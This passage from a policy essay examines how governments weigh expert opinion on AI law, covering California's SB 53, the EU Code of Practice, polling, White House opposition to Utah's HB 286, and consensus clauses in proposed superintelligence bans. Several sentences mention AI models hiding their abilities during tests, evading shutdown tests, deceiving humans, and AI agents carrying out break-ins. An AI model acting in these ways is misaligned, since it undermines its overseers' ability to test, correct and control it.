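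The advice also changed between drafts. Bommasani and colleagues received more than 60 comments on their March version, at least a quarter of them from industry. The final report put more emphasis on starting with a narrow definition of reportable incidents. When legislators later narrowed SB 53's definition, they may have been following the experts, the companies, or experts whom companies had persuaded. The working group summarised the comments without naming the commenters, so the published record does not show which of these happened.

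### Where experts and companies disagreed

The second test sets aside every provision that both sides wanted. Outside scrutiny is the clearest remaining case. The working group called third-party risk assessment essential, but the experts' side lost when legislators removed the audits to address opposition concerns. The audits only partly matched the advice, since they would have checked compliance with the law and not the models themselves. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had also already proposed adding third-party audits to SB 1047 in 2024.

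Business groups made three other requests that the September text did not meet: at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty, permission to withhold sensitive information without justifying each redaction, and no special whistleblower rules. The maximum fine did fall from $10 million to $1 million, but the groups still called it excessive.

The business groups agreed with the working group about company size, quoting the report's warning that small developers can build risky models. Legislators went against both and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. Anthropic, unlike the business groups, praised the exemptions for smaller companies. An analyst who codes "industry" as a single actor would miss this disagreement within industry.

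Counting wins is also misleading because some points matter more than others. A company might accept losing three arguments about redactions if the bill dropped audits. The count also leaves out pressure that nobody put in writing. Wiener had already lost one bill to a veto, so he may have given up the audits to secure Newsom's signature.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Office appointed 13 independent experts, including Bengio, as chairs and vice-chairs to draft the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, with comments from nearly 1,000 participants. They published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final text followed in July 2025. These experts almost certainly influenced the wording, but it is harder to determine who influenced them.

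Companies that build the models had dedicated workshops with the chairs. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate lobbying, argued in April 2025 that this privileged access had weakened the Code.

One change between drafts shows how hard that claim is to test. Early drafts listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that signatories had to assess, and the third draft moved it to a list of additional risks to consider. Companies had reason to welcome a shorter compulsory list, but the chairs may equally have concluded that discrimination did not fit the AI Act's definition of systemic risk. An analyst would need company comments and workshop records dated between the two drafts to tell these explanations apart.

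Because the Code is voluntary, the chairs had to consider what companies would sign, which gave companies influence even when they said nothing. Meta refused to sign the final version.

### How companies influence policy

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), by Wei and colleagues, uses interviews with 17 AI policy experts to study US regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation towards its own interests and away from the public's. Fifteen interviewees mentioned agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems policymakers discuss. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten influence over academic research, and nine the management of information. The interviewees worried mainly that capture would produce no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals over others.

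These figures show how many interviewees mentioned a channel, not how much it changed any law, and 17 people cannot represent everyone who works on AI policy. The interviews are most useful for showing where the first two tests could fail. Comparing drafts will miss company influence if companies set the agenda before anyone writes a draft. If companies shape academic research, expert advice is no longer independent of company preferences.

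*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI regulation is especially open to capture because officials often need technical knowledge that companies hold. Tran and colleagues tested one version of this concern on 2,664 comments about 40 federal proposals and requests for information. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society supplied more research and legal sources. The result counts against the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone. It offers little insight into private meetings, and the researchers did not test whether the evidence in the comments changed any rule.

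### Many decisions at once

The model for the third test is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), in which Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied 1,779 proposed changes to US policy between 1981 and 2002. For each, they used a national survey to estimate support among people with middle incomes and those at the 90th percentile. They also recorded the positions of major interest groups and checked whether the government adopted the change within four years.

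An equivalent study of AI law could estimate

*P*(adopted) = *α* + *β*₁*E* + *β*₂*C* + *β*₃*V*,

where *E*, *C* and *V* are support among experts, companies and voters. The coefficient *β*₁ shows how much the chance of adoption rises with expert support when the other two stay the same. It would still not prove causation, since something outside the equation could move both experts and legislators.

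Gilens and Page found that affluent people and organised interest groups had substantial independent influence on US policy, while average citizens had little or none. The government adopted about 18 percent of proposed changes when one in five affluent people supported them, and about 45 percent when four in five did.

The main criticism is that middle-income and affluent people usually wanted the same thing, which makes their influence hard to separate. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) found that the two groups disagreed on only 185 of the proposals. The affluent got their way on 53 percent of these and middle-income people on 47 percent. Average citizens may therefore often get what they want, even if only because richer people want it too.

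A rough calculation shows that AI law is far from having enough decisions for such a study. Suppose expert support raised the chance of adoption from 18 to 45 percent. An analyst would need about 90 independent decisions, half with expert support and half without, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If expert and company preferences had a correlation of 0.78, as the two income groups' preferences did, the variance of the estimate would grow by a factor of 1/(1 − 0.78²), or about 2.6, and the analyst would need roughly 230 decisions.

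Few governments had passed binding rules for frontier developers by early December 2026, so a test has few cases to draw on. Splitting each law into provisions creates more data points but adds few independent decisions, because legislators bargain over a bill as a whole. States also copy one another. Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, so a similar law elsewhere may partly repeat California's decision.

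Including failed bills would add cases, since state legislators introduce hundreds of AI bills a year. But for most of these bills, nobody has asked a defined group of experts what policy they wanted. Researchers who want to run this test later would have to record the preferences of experts, companies and voters before each vote, so that the outcome can't influence the answers.

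## When a government has good reason to depart from expert opinion

Even if an analyst could prove that California's legislators dropped audits from SB 53 against expert advice, the legislators were not necessarily wrong. That depends on how much authority the advice had. Critics of using expert opinion as a standard for law make five main objections, each of which justifies some departures from expert advice but not others.

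### Knowing AI and knowing regulation

An engineer who can show that a model hides its abilities during a test may not know whether a state agency could hire people to run such tests, or whether a court would accept the results. Once experts have endorsed outside audits, most of the remaining questions are administrative or legal, such as who will train and pay the auditors and what happens when a company disputes their findings.

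In *Judgment Under Siege* (2005), Sheila Jasanoff, a Harvard scholar who studies the relationship between science and government, argues that policymakers rarely ask questions that scientists can answer from within their own disciplines. Policymakers want a balanced opinion, based on incomplete knowledge, on issues that lie "within nobody's precise disciplinary competence". On this view, adding lawyers and economists to a panel helps, but the panel's opinion on a licensing law would still be a judgement rather than a scientific finding, whatever mix of specialists it included.

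The objection is valid for experts' views on how to design rules, but not for their views on AI itself. If they say that a model can evade a shutdown test, a government is unlikely to have a better source. Legislators have no special competence in regulation either, and depend on advisers for it. If the experts have misjudged how a rule would work, officials should be able to say what would go wrong, for instance that companies would send more incident reports than the agency could read. The right response to a problem like that is usually to define incidents more narrowly or hire more staff, and only sometimes to have no rule.

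### Values

Deciding how long patients should wait for new medicines in exchange for a slightly lower risk of catastrophe requires no knowledge of machine learning, so an AI researcher's answer has no more authority than a nurse's.

Pielke (2007), in *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, the closing chapter of his book *The Honest Broker*, warns that scientists often use their authority to promote a cause while presenting themselves as neutral. In an online series of the same name, Pielke describes four roles that an expert can play:

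- A pure scientist does research and stays out of policy.
- A science arbiter answers a decision-maker's factual questions.
- An issue advocate tries to narrow the choice, often to a single option.
- An honest broker clarifies the options or adds new ones, and leaves the choice to others.

Pielke compares the honest broker to a travel website, which shows people where they could go without telling them where they should. He accepts open advocacy but objects to the "stealth issue advocate", who hides a political preference behind science.

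By this standard, an expert who says in a survey that the law should require audits is a legitimate issue advocate. A politician who then presents the survey's result as what science requires engages in stealth advocacy. California's 2025 working group came closer to honest brokering because it took no position on any bill, although its recommendations favoured some options over others.

How much weight a government should give experts depends partly on one's view of democracy. Pielke's book contrasts two views, according to a review in American Scientist. In the first, which he names after James Madison, scientists compete with other interest groups, so a government may side with their opponents as in any other dispute. In the second, named after the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, experts inform officials about the available options. A government that accepts the second view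 can still reject the experts' preferred option, but it should show that it considered that option.

Jasanoff doubts that anyone can separate facts from values in advance. In *Expertise and Regulatory Science*, she writes that people draw the boundary between science and policy while giving advice, so scientists and politicians can both try to move it. During the 2004 US election, prominent scientists accused President George W. Bush of betraying science, partly over his limited support for embryonic stem cell research. Bush answered that he had to balance science with ethics, where politicians have acknowledged authority. A president could likewise call any dispute about AI testing a question of values, and researchers could call a pause a technical necessity.

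Experts can give advice that leaves the value judgement open. Suppose they estimate that yearly audits would lower the probability of a catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points and delay new models by one month (both numbers are invented). That is five months of delay per percentage point. If delay is the only drawback, anyone willing to accept more than five months per point should want the audits, and a government that accepts both estimates but refuses the audits must think a one-point reduction in risk doesn't justify a five-month delay. It is entitled to think so, and voters can decide whether they agree.

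Jasanoff's main concern is accountability. She argues that governments tend to check whether the science is good or the experts are unbiased, and neglect the institutions through which experts give advice. An anonymous survey provides little accountability, because a legislator cannot call in the respondents and ask them to defend their answers. A committee with named members and published reasons is more accountable, and Pielke also thinks committees make the best honest brokers. A government therefore needs a stronger justification for rejecting a committee's reasoned report than for departing from a survey percentage.

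### Estimates of extinction

Narayanan and Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that a probability carries no authority by itself. They consider three ways a forecaster could justify one. The first is to use records of similar cases, as insurers do, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has ever happened. The second is to use a theory, as astronomers do when they estimate the risk of an asteroid impact from physics and from thousands of smaller impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and its governance will develop. The third is personal judgement, which varies enormously between forecasters. In the 2022 study by Karger and colleagues, the middle half of AI experts' estimates still ranged from 0.25 to 12 percent after a tournament in which participants spent months trying to persuade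 one another.

A good record on other questions is weak evidence that a forecaster estimates very rare dangers accurately. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability, and a second does the same except that she never goes below 1 percent. She greatly exaggerates very rare dangers, but this hardly affects her average score. If *ε* is her lower limit, the difference between their average scores is of order *ε*² under the logarithmic scoring rule, while the random variation in an average of *N* forecasts shrinks only as 1/√*N*. Telling the two apart therefore takes about 1/*ε*⁴ forecasts, or a hundred million when *ε* is 0.01. Under the Brier score, another common rule, it takes about a trillion.

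Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not restrict AI development based on such numbers, because a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

The best reply is that refusing to act also depends on an estimate. By the earlier inequality, a government that weighs expected outcomes should reject a measure only if it thinks *p* − *q* is smaller than *C*/*H*. If the measure costs $10 billion and the catastrophe would do $10 trillion of damage (invented numbers again), the government should reject it only if it expects the measure to lower the risk by less than 0.1 percentage points. No record of similar cases supports that estimate either. One reader made a similar point in a comment on the essay, asking how Narayanan and Kapoor could be so unsure about the risk and still say that restrictions are likely to increase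 it.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict freedom. This is a reasonable default, but how strongly it counts against a measure depends on how much freedom the measure takes away. It is a serious obstacle to a pause or a licensing scheme justified only by an estimate of extinction risk, but a much smaller one to a duty to publish a safety plan or report an incident. They also favour policies that would be useful even if the risk were negligible. These duties probably qualify, because they also help with harms that have already happened, such as the break-ins by AI agents in 2026.

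Another reader pointed out that both sides need to estimate what a policy would change, but it is unclear what "doing nothing" means when companies already work on controlling their models because customers want reliable products. An expert's probability of doom may or may not account for that work, so an analyst should ask for *p* and *q* under stated conditions.

### Futures that come to look inevitable

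Asking AI experts how to prepare for AGI can make its arrival seem settled. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that predictions about it depend heavily on beliefs that technical knowledge can't confirm. They identify three questions that divide "transformationalists", who expect AI to transform society, from sceptics:

- Can anything non-biological be intelligent, and could people tell if it was?
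- How far into the future can anyone predict technology?
- Will innovation accelerate, continue steadily or stall?

Surveys can hide these assumptions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used expert polls in his book *Superintelligence* to argue that human-level AI was likely by mid-century. Fisher and Severini point out that about 68 percent of the respondents in the more recent poll came from conferences run by the people who conducted it. United Nations Secretary-General António Guterres cited warnings from scientists and experts in June 2023 without mentioning how divided the field was.

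Fisher and Severini's most important claim is that the belief that AGI is inevitable reinforces itself. If companies and governments think AGI is coming regardless, each has a reason to build it first, and their race could bring about the future they expected. To counter this, Fisher and Severini want political theorists and philosophers, including philosophers of history, science and technology, to count as experts too.

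Sceptics also make assumptions, so a government that ignores the transformationalists is still relying on a view of the future. Theodore Modis, a critic of the idea of endless exponential growth, predicted in 2005 that internet use would level off at about 72 percent of the population. According to Fisher and Severini, the American figure is now about 92 percent. More recently, the LEAP panel's expert forecasts of mathematical ability were too cautious.

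An analyst can reduce the problem by including sceptics and asking conditional questions, such as what the law should require if a model can carry out a cyberattack without human help. Someone who expects AGI next year and someone who thinks it is impossible could give the same answer. Lawmakers can write rules for existing models without settling whether or when AGI will arrive.

### Voters

When experts and voters disagree, a democracy seems to have a strong reason to side with the voters. Voters live with the consequences of the policy, such as a cyberattack on their hospital or a cure that arrives late, and they can vote out a legislator but not an expert who answered a survey. Jasanoff (2013), in *Watching the Watchers*, asks who holds science advisers accountable for their advice. The usual answer is other scientists, which gives the public no say.

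It is harder than headlines suggest to establish whether the public and experts disagree about AI. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects five American polls from Fox News, CBS News with YouGov, Quinnipiac University, AP-NORC, and The Economist with YouGov. In each, between 55 and 77 percent said that AI was moving too fast or that companies should slow down or stop.

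| Poll (2026) | Respondents | Subject of the question | Result | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters | Speed of the use of AI in the US | 59% too quick | 64% | 54% |
| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | What US companies should do about the speed of AI research and development | 55% slow down or stop | 68% | 41% |
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | What US companies should do about developing powerful AI | 77% slow down or stop until safety can be evaluated | Not published | Not published |
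| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | Speed of AI's development in the US | 64% too fast | 76% | 54% |
| The Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters | Speed of AI's advance | 71% too quick | 82% | 59% |

The lowest and highest results come from polls taken about a week apart, both asking what companies should do. CBS News and YouGov offered slowing down or stopping without giving a reason. Quinnipiac described both as lasting until someone could evaluate the systems' safety, and gave no matching reason for keeping the current pace. Thirty percent chose to stop in Quinnipiac's poll, compared with 12 percent in the CBS News and YouGov poll. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow development but not stop it, which fairly summarizes its own poll.

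None of these five questions was about a law. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that when AP-NORC also asked about government, eight in ten adults wanted it to give high priority to keeping AI under human control. Similar shares of Democrats and Republicans agreed, but respondents could give innovation the same priority, so the result doesn't show which they would choose if the two conflicted.

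The public seems keener than the experts to slow AI down. The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 and the security practitioners surveyed in 2026 both split about evenly on the pace of AI development. A government that refuses to slow AI down is therefore closer to these two groups than to the public. The researchers might answer differently now, as the small Cybernews survey suggests.

If the gap between voters and experts is real, a legislator needs to know what causes it. CBS News found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. If voters want to slow down because they misunderstand what current models can do, the government has reason to follow the experts and explain why. But voters may understand the models and care more about keeping their jobs than about getting new products sooner, in which case the experts have no special claim to overrule them. The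 polls don't show whether voters disagree with experts because of a misunderstanding or because of different priorities.

Experts and the public both seem to want outside scrutiny of powerful AI models. Nearly all the GovAI experts wanted companies to commission audits before releasing such models, and most voters in the AI Policy Institute's poll preferred required government review to voluntary review. No federal law requires either. The comparison is imperfect because the experts were judging company practice and the voter poll came from an advocacy group. Still, a government that rejects outside scrutiny can't easily justify its position by saying that voters disagree with the experts.

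*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. This weakens a government's argument that voters care more about other things. The Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and Lau and colleagues see a mandate to address AI policy. However, it is unclear what the policy should be, and someone angry about a local data centre may have no view on audits. AP-NORC found that only 31 percent approved of President Trump's handling of AI, but also that 39 percent trusted neither party to handle it well.

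The democratic objection establishes that elected officials have the right to make the final decision. But winning an election doesn't make their factual claims true, and voters can't hold them to account for a choice without hearing the reasons for it.

### The Trump administration's reasons

The administration's most prominent reason for rejecting new guardrails is competition with China. Hendrix reports that in September, when reporters asked about calls to slow down, Trump said the United States was ahead and that "whoever wins AI, wins". In a November interview covered in Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*, he said that if America didn't have the technology, China would, leaving the United States at "an unbelievable disadvantage". He also said that he didn't "mind guardrails" and would work with Democrats on them, provided the guardrails did not put the United States in "a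 deep second position".

He also presents AI as a source of wealth. Hindustan Times' *'AI almost completely good, but won't allow it to be stifled'* quotes him telling leaders at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit on 19 November that AI was "unleashing extraordinary prosperity and growth". He added that it had "some bad elements", which required careful management.

Reporters heard one objection in the same speech differently. Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) reports that Trump opposed any form of "globalist regulation", while Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* reports the phrase as "robust regulation". The first version is mainly about other countries controlling American technology. The second would also rule out a strong American law, so anyone judging the speech would need to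 check the recording.

Trump has also disputed the danger. According to Financial Express, he said in September that AI would not take over the world and that "the whole thing is a hoax". *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Trump and his allies consider the AI companies' own calls for a coordinated slowdown overblown or self-serving.

The argument about China is strongest against a pause that applies only to American companies, because such a pause could increase the danger by letting less careful developers take the lead. Experts on either side of the wider debate could accept this point. The argument is much weaker against a requirement to publish a safety plan, because meeting it takes few engineers away from building models.

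It also loses some force if Trump is wrong that China has "no guardrails". 24hod.sk's *Trump odmieta medzinárodné regulácie AI. Bojí sa, že ohrozia jeho superinteligenciu* (2026), a Slovak news report, says that President Xi Jinping has called for AI laws, monitoring and early-warning systems. His call doesn't show that such laws exist, but Garekar also describes China as pursuing its own AI governance. The administration also doesn't object to every burden on the industry. Days before the APEC speech, according to Business Standard, it issued a rule requiring data centre operators in five countries to get a licence before giving Chinese customers access to advanced American chips.

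### A test for reading a gap

An analyst who sees a gap between policy and expert opinion should first check that experts judged the specific measure and agreed on it. Trump's refusal to slow AI down doesn't count as a gap, because the larger surveys found experts divided on how fast AI should develop. If there is a gap, the analyst should then find out how the government explains it.

| The government's answer | What it should provide | When the answer counts against it |
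|---|---|---|
| It disputes the facts | Evidence that experts can examine | It has no such evidence, or contradicts itself elsewhere |
| It weighs the goals differently | A statement of what it is giving up, and for what | The measure hardly affects the goal it names, or the trade-off depends on a false claim |
| It doubts that the measure works | An account of what would go wrong | The problem doesn't apply to this measure, or the government also rejects versions that would fix it |
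| It gives no reason | | Almost always; if the reason is secret, it can brief legislators in private |

A government's most respectable reason for departing from expert opinion is that it weighs goals differently, since experts can't show that its weighing is mistaken. This reason is also the easiest to misuse, because officials can name an important goal without showing that the measure experts recommend threatens it.

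The White House opposed HB 286, a Utah bill by the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia, which Broadband Breakfast describes in *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill applied to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with the heaviest duties for those earning at least $500 million a year. These companies would have had to publish safety plans, including plans to protect children who use their popular chatbots, and report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days. The bill would also have given whistleblowers a right to sue.

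The experts GovAI surveyed supported published safety strategies and incident reports, and most of those surveyed by Uuk and colleagues thought whistleblower protection would work. Neither survey asked whether a state should impose these duties or leave them to Congress, so there is probably a gap in the evidence on that question.

On 12 February 2026 a White House office wrote to the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill had passed a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. The sentence Broadband Breakfast quotes from the letter gives no reason for the opposition. If the rest of the letter doesn't either, this counts against the administration. Calling the bill unfixable makes the omission worse, because someone who doubts that a measure will work can normally suggest an amendment.

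The administration's other statements suggest what its reasons might have been. It could dispute the facts, as Trump did when he called the danger a hoax. But he has since said that AI has bad elements that need careful management, and HB 286 did not depend on a prediction that machines would take over. In February the administration could still have called serious incidents hypothetical, but it no longer can after the summer's break-ins.

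If the reason was competition with China, the administration would have to explain how the Utah bill threatened America's lead. California's SB 53 already required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. Utah's child protection plans and separate reporting rules would have added some work, but they seem unlikely to have ended that lead.

A more plausible reason is that states are the wrong place to regulate AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that a White House framework in March called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, says that conflicting state rules confuse companies and burden small businesses most. His group's chief economist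 estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. But that figure covers state AI laws in general, and about $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue the economist expects from faster AI adoption, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A bill aimed at a few very large developers would have cost small businesses little.

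The White House can't settle the matter by appealing to voters either, because Utah's legislators are also elected. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.

Keith reports that Fiefia plans to reintroduce his bill in the coming session. If the administration opposes it again on the grounds that it wants one national standard, it can show that it is sincere by supporting the same duties in a federal law. It would need a different reason to oppose them there.

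## Making expert consensus a condition in law

A legislature could also pass a ban that it may lift only once experts agree. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before" there is "broad scientific consensus" that the work "will be done safely and controllably", as well as strong public buy-in. Tens of thousands of people have signed it, including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Many signatories are members of the public, however, so the total is weak evidence of scientific opinion.

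The surveys in the earlier sections had no legal force. If a parliament enacted the Statement, a survey result could decide whether an engineer's work was a crime, and the wording would matter far more than in a petition. "Not lifted before" sets a minimum, so a government could keep the ban even after both conditions were met. "Will be done safely" is partly a forecast about how companies will behave. An expert who thinks a safe method exists but expects a company to cut corners would agree that superintelligence *can* be safe but disagree that it *will* be.

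Public buy-in is no easier to measure. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, reports a poll that the institute released with the Statement. In it, 64 percent of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5 percent supported the status quo of unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that 95 percent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. He seems to have subtracted the 5 percent from 100, which would count anyone who was unsure as an opponent. A company could claim buy-in by counting unsure people as supporters.

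### The condition in a draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* describes one form the prohibition could take. Under the proposed treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations and restrict research that advances towards superintelligence, potentially for decades. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published the paper in the 2026 proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence.

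Scher and colleagues quote the Statement's condition in their introduction, but in their own plan expert consensus is only one of several possible grounds for lifting the halt. Experts would have to agree that methods of alignment, meaning ways of making an AI pursue the goals people intend, work for superintelligence. Other possible grounds are a research field with a years-long record of solving alignment problems, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. Scher and colleagues don't say which experts would have to agree or how many, and they don't include public buy-in among the grounds.

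The draft treaty would give the power to lift the halt to an executive council, which would have to act by consensus. Its first members would be the United States and China. China could therefore keep the halt in place even if every scientist had declared superintelligence safe, and the two governments together could end it even if most scientists objected.

Scher and colleagues also foresee a situation that a consensus clause can't resolve. World leaders might suspect that a secret project is about to build superintelligence despite the treaty, while scientists still aren't convinced that anyone can build it safely. The leaders would then have to weigh the danger of the secret project against the danger of ending the treaty and building superintelligence themselves.

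### What a clause has to settle

A workable clause has to settle seven points. The rules in this table are invented, and a legislature could reasonably choose others.

| Point | Possible rule | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Proposition | Experts vote on whether people could correct or shut down the system an applicant describes, if the applicant builds it by the stated method | Some experts judge the method and others judge the company |
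| Deciding body | A public agency runs the vote and certifies the result | Each side announces its own consensus |
| Eligible experts | The agency draws 200 names at random from a list it compiles by a published rule before anyone applies | Each side recruits voters |
| Threshold | Two-thirds of the 200 must agree; silence and "unsure" count as not agreeing | Courts have to decide whether 60 percent is "broad" |
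| Frequency | One vote every two years, with an extra vote if someone finds a serious flaw in an approved method | A developer keeps asking until it gets lucky |
| Challenge | For 60 days, anyone the result affects can ask a court to check the procedure | A rigged vote stands, or lawsuits never end |
| No consensus | The prohibition stays in force | Nobody knows whether development is legal |

The limit on frequency matters because repeated panels could reach the two-thirds threshold by chance. Suppose 62 percent of everyone on the list agrees. A random panel of 200 would still have about an 8 percent chance of reaching the threshold. If a developer could demand a new panel every month, the chance that at least one would reach it within a year would be about 64 percent, even if nobody on the list changed their mind.

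In the United States, the choice of deciding body also raises a constitutional problem, because Congress cannot freely hand its power to private people. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let a majority of the coal industry set wages and hours for the rest. In *Currin v. Wallace* (1939), it upheld a law that let the government require tobacco inspections at a market only if two-thirds of the growers who voted agreed. Congress had written the inspection rules and made their use depend on the vote. A consensus clause would probably be safer if it followed the tobacco law. Congress would write the prohibition and the terms for lifting it, and the experts would answer one question of fact.

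### How the threshold changes the outcome

Suppose 70 percent of the experts in the agency's vote agree that the system would be safe, 20 percent disagree and 10 percent are unsure. The table shows the legal outcome at three thresholds. The last column is for the opposite kind of law, which permits development unless the same share of experts agree that the system would be *unsafe*. It assumes that the 20 percent who disagree would call the system unsafe.

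| Threshold | Law that prohibits until experts agree it is safe | Law that permits until experts agree it is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Development becomes legal | Development stays legal |
| 67% | Development becomes legal | Development stays legal |
| 90% | Development stays illegal | Development stays legal |

With a 90 percent threshold, neither side has a consensus, so the starting position decides the outcome. The developer would need another 20 experts in every hundred. Persuading all ten who are unsure would bring it only to 80 percent, so it would also have to win over half of its opponents. Leaving the unsure out of the total would bring it only to 78 percent (70 out of 90).

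A threshold of 67 percent has a different weakness. The developer's margin is three points, so seven changed votes on a panel of 200 would reverse the result. When prison sentences depend on a finding, the law should also state the date it takes effect and protect anyone who relied on an earlier one.

### Who has to prove what

The main argument for the condition is that it puts the burden of proof on developers. Without it, a government has to show that the danger is real to stop a project, which is difficult when nothing similar has happened. Under the condition, the company has to show that its method works. This seems fair, since the company has the models, the test results and the money for more research. It would also have a reason to publish evidence it might otherwise keep private. Russell describes the Statement as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", because it only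 demands adequate safety measures for a technology that its own developers say could cause human extinction.

His description holds only if developers can meet the condition, and a determined minority could prevent that. With a 90 percent threshold and 100 voters, 11 people can block approval indefinitely. Some may object on grounds that safety evidence could not address. According to Hardin, Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader who signed the Statement, calls creating superintelligent machines immoral and unnecessary as well as dangerous. An expert who shares his view might vote against a method she believes is safe.

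Such strategic answers could easily change the result. If 75 of 100 experts believe a method is safe but ten of them vote no for other reasons, recorded support is 65 percent, just short of a two-thirds threshold. Experts who own shares in the applicant have a temptation to vote yes even if they believe the method is unsafe. The agency could require signed reasons for each vote, which would make a dishonest answer harder to defend. But signatures would also expose company employees to pressure from their employers. A secret ballot would protect them but would hide the reasons.

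Honest experts may also lack the evidence they need. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in very advanced systems, when people could no longer recover from a mistake. If they are right, success with weaker systems may never convince enough people, and the prohibition would be permanent in practice. People who share their view of the danger would consider that the correct outcome, but those who expect great benefits from superintelligence would say its supporters should openly defend it as a ban.

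The clause would also make a place on the list of experts politically valuable. The 70 percent in the example could come from 80 conference authors, three-quarters of whom agree, and 20 safety researchers, half of whom agree. If legislators changed the mix to 60 authors and 40 safety researchers, support would fall to 65 percent even though nobody had changed their mind. Companies and campaigners would have good reason to lobby over the eligibility rule and to fund the jobs and fellowships that qualify people for the list.

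### A permanent ban with expert advisers

The Sanders–Casar bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, avoids these problems by giving expert agreement no legal effect. Sanders's Senate office announced the bill on 3 September 2026 in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, and the sponsors introduced it on 23 September. The ban has no release condition, so even if every AI researcher in the country came to believe that superintelligence was safe, it would stay illegal until Congress changed the law.

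Experts would advise a new Department of Artificial Intelligence instead. The sponsors' early summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes an advisory board that gives "independent scientific and technical advice". Sanders described a larger role for experts in the press release reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, saying that the country's most knowledgeable scientists would develop the safety rules. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the department would make the rules, with the board's advice.

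The condition for ending the bill's pause on advanced AI is administrative. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the pause covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations and ends once the department has its full staff and has set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems. Without scientists' agreement, a president could end the pause by hurrying through weak rules or prolong it by leaving the department's posts empty. An earlier bill, which Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March 2026, used a political condition. It would stop the construction of new data centres until legislation protects the public from the dangers of AI.

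The sponsors changed their definition of superintelligence after announcing the bill and before introducing it. The early summary covers systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, which would include AGI. The introduced version covers only systems that exceed it across most domains. An expert who endorsed the ban in early September may therefore have endorsed a broader ban than the one before Congress.

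Accounts of the bill also differ on how it treats warning signs. Roll Call reports that Casar highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive humans or modify their own functions. Stan, citing the sponsors' section-by-section summary, describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for. If the bill bans any system that can deceive people, it could cover models already in use.

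The bill had no number on the day the sponsors introduced it. Cappelletti thought it unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. If both chambers have not passed it when that Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and the sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Even some AI safety campaigners have withheld full support. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach".

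### How the Montreal Protocol uses experts

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, gives experts less power than a binding vote would but more than a purely advisory board has. Article 6 requires member countries to review their controls on ozone-destroying chemicals at least every four years, using the available scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. They must convene panels of experts at least a year before each review. Three panels now cover the science of the ozone layer, the effects of its loss, and technology and economics.

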